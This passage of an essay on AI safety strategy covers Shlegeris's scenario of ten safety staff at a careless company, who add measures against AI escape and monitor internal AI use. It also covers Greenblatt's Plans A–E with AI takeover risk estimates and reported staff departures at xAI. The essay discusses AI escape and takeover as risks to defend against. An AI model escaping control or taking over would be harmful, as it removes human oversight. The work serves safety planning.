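The objection hardly applies to techniques with a low safety tax, but the low-tax techniques in Dung and Mai's table also tend to fail together. Researchers who want to help under a careless leader might therefore do the most good by lowering the tax on one of the high-tax techniques, since that would widen the range of methods a reluctant company might accept.

One proposal that doesn't require persuading a company's managers is to publish many stories about well-behaved AI, in the hope that future models will learn from them. It comes from a commenter on *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans*, who doubts that it would have much effect. But it would be cheap and could hardly interfere with anything else. The only such project the commenter knew of had a $5,000 grant. A developer could filter the stories out of its training data, but would have little reason to.

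### What ten employees could do

The ten employees in Shlegeris's scenario have much the same jobs as the safety staff of a responsible company. They can gather concrete evidence of danger to change their colleagues' minds, add measures that make it harder for an AI to escape or do other serious harm, and do alignment research aimed at producing an AI they could trust to take over more of the work. But they would have far less money and influence. Shlegeris imagines them with about 3% of the company's computing power and enough freedom to start projects without much permission.

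Any safety measure the ten people install must place little burden on everyone else at the company. If it slows another team down, the company will remove it. Complicated work is fine as long as the ten people do it themselves. Shlegeris says all they can do is make it easier for the company to let them carry on than to fire them.

Ten people would fall well short of what careful developers hope to achieve. Shlegeris suggests that a truly cautious company would want less than a 1% chance of its AIs escaping in the first year of use. He does not expect the ten to reach that, but thinks they could substantially reduce the risk if they chose their projects well.

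Some replies to the post are much less hopeful. One commenter, drawing on experience at Google, thought that almost no useful safety measure leaves everyone else's work unaffected, since even asking a busy engineer how a system works takes up the engineer's time. The commenter later conceded that the ten might manage to review logs of the company's internal AI use after the fact, particularly if they combined this with analysis the company wanted anyway.

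The same commenter doubted the 3% figure. Ten people out of a thousand researchers would make up 1% of the staff, and a company that did not value their work would probably give them less than their share, perhaps 0.3%. The commenter thought they could still do useful work with 0.3%, so who the ten are is a more serious problem. Several people in the discussion thought that ten safety researchers picked at random would achieve little, and Shlegeris agreed that at least some of them would need unusual drive and political skill.

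The company might also work around the ten. It could keep teams from sharing information, or stop hiring people who worry about misalignment, seeing them as troublemakers. If AI did most of the work, executives could move the most advanced project to a small trusted group that excluded the ten. The company could also stop employees from publishing evidence of danger, so that they could only try to persuade their own managers or leak it.

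Events at xAI suggest that these worries are realistic. Bloomberg's *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety* (2026) reports a lawsuit by Devin Kim, an engineer who says he repeatedly complained that the company was neglecting safety. He alleges that xAI fired him in September 2025, shortly before he was due to present to its leaders on the subject. No court has ruled on the claim. If it is true, gathering evidence to change minds can be the riskiest job Shlegeris describes, although it needs the least computing power.

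Senior support can disappear too. Jimmy Ba, the co-founder who led research and safety at xAI, left in February 2026, according to Fortune's *Half of xAI founding team has left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026). A former employee quoted in The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* said there was "zero safety whatsoever in the company", though people who have left a company may judge it harshly. Musk said some of the departures were part of a restructuring to work faster. xAI has since agreed to testing by CAISI and promised to hire an auditor, which suggests that outside pressure can achieve things its own staff could not.

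Many worried employees have left AI companies, and each departure makes the ten-person scenario harder to arrange. Shlegeris usually advises people against leaving a company with very few safety staff, though he says it depends on their skills. He thinks an extra person matters much less at Anthropic, which already has many. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, reckons that everyone in the industry working to make AI safe might still fit on one transatlantic flight.

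### One estimate of what willingness is worth

Ryan Greenblatt, who helped Shlegeris develop these ideas, has tried to quantify the difference that willingness makes. *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) sets out plans for progressively less political support, down to a Plan E in which hardly anybody makes an effort.

| Plan | Support it needs | Time it provides for safety work |
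|---|---|---|
| A | Strong international cooperation | About 10 years |
| B | The US government secures a lead and uses it | 1–3 years |
| C | The leading company spends its own lead on safety | 2–9 months |
| D | A small team inside a company, with little computing power | No comparable lead |
| E | Almost none | No comparable lead |

Plan A resembles the AI Futures Project's scenario of the same name, in which governments slow AI development together. Plan C is the careful-leader strategy, but it ends with a fairly hasty handover of research to AI. Plan D is close to the ten-employees scenario, in which the employees would try to get useful safety research out of the company's AI and prepare for a handover that might be safe. Under Plan E, the main task is to build the political will for something better.

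Greenblatt estimates the risk of AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E, according to an abstract of the essay. These are one researcher's judgements, and nobody can check them against past cases. Part of the gap may reflect other differences between the two scenarios, since governments capable of a ten-year agreement would probably handle many other problems better. Still, anyone who accepts even half of the gap would have to count the willingness of companies and governments to cooperate among the largest influences on the outcome.

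Greenblatt thinks that safety advocates should mainly try to advance Plans C and D, given both how likely and how dangerous each situation is. This gives a lot of responsibility to the leaders and staff of AI companies. Plan C also looks harder now than it may have in 2025. It requires a lead of at least two months, but Claude Fable 5.2's lead over the next public model lasted eight days. Anthropic might have had a longer lead in private, but it would have to know that to use the extra time safely, and its rivals have good reason to keep their progress secret.
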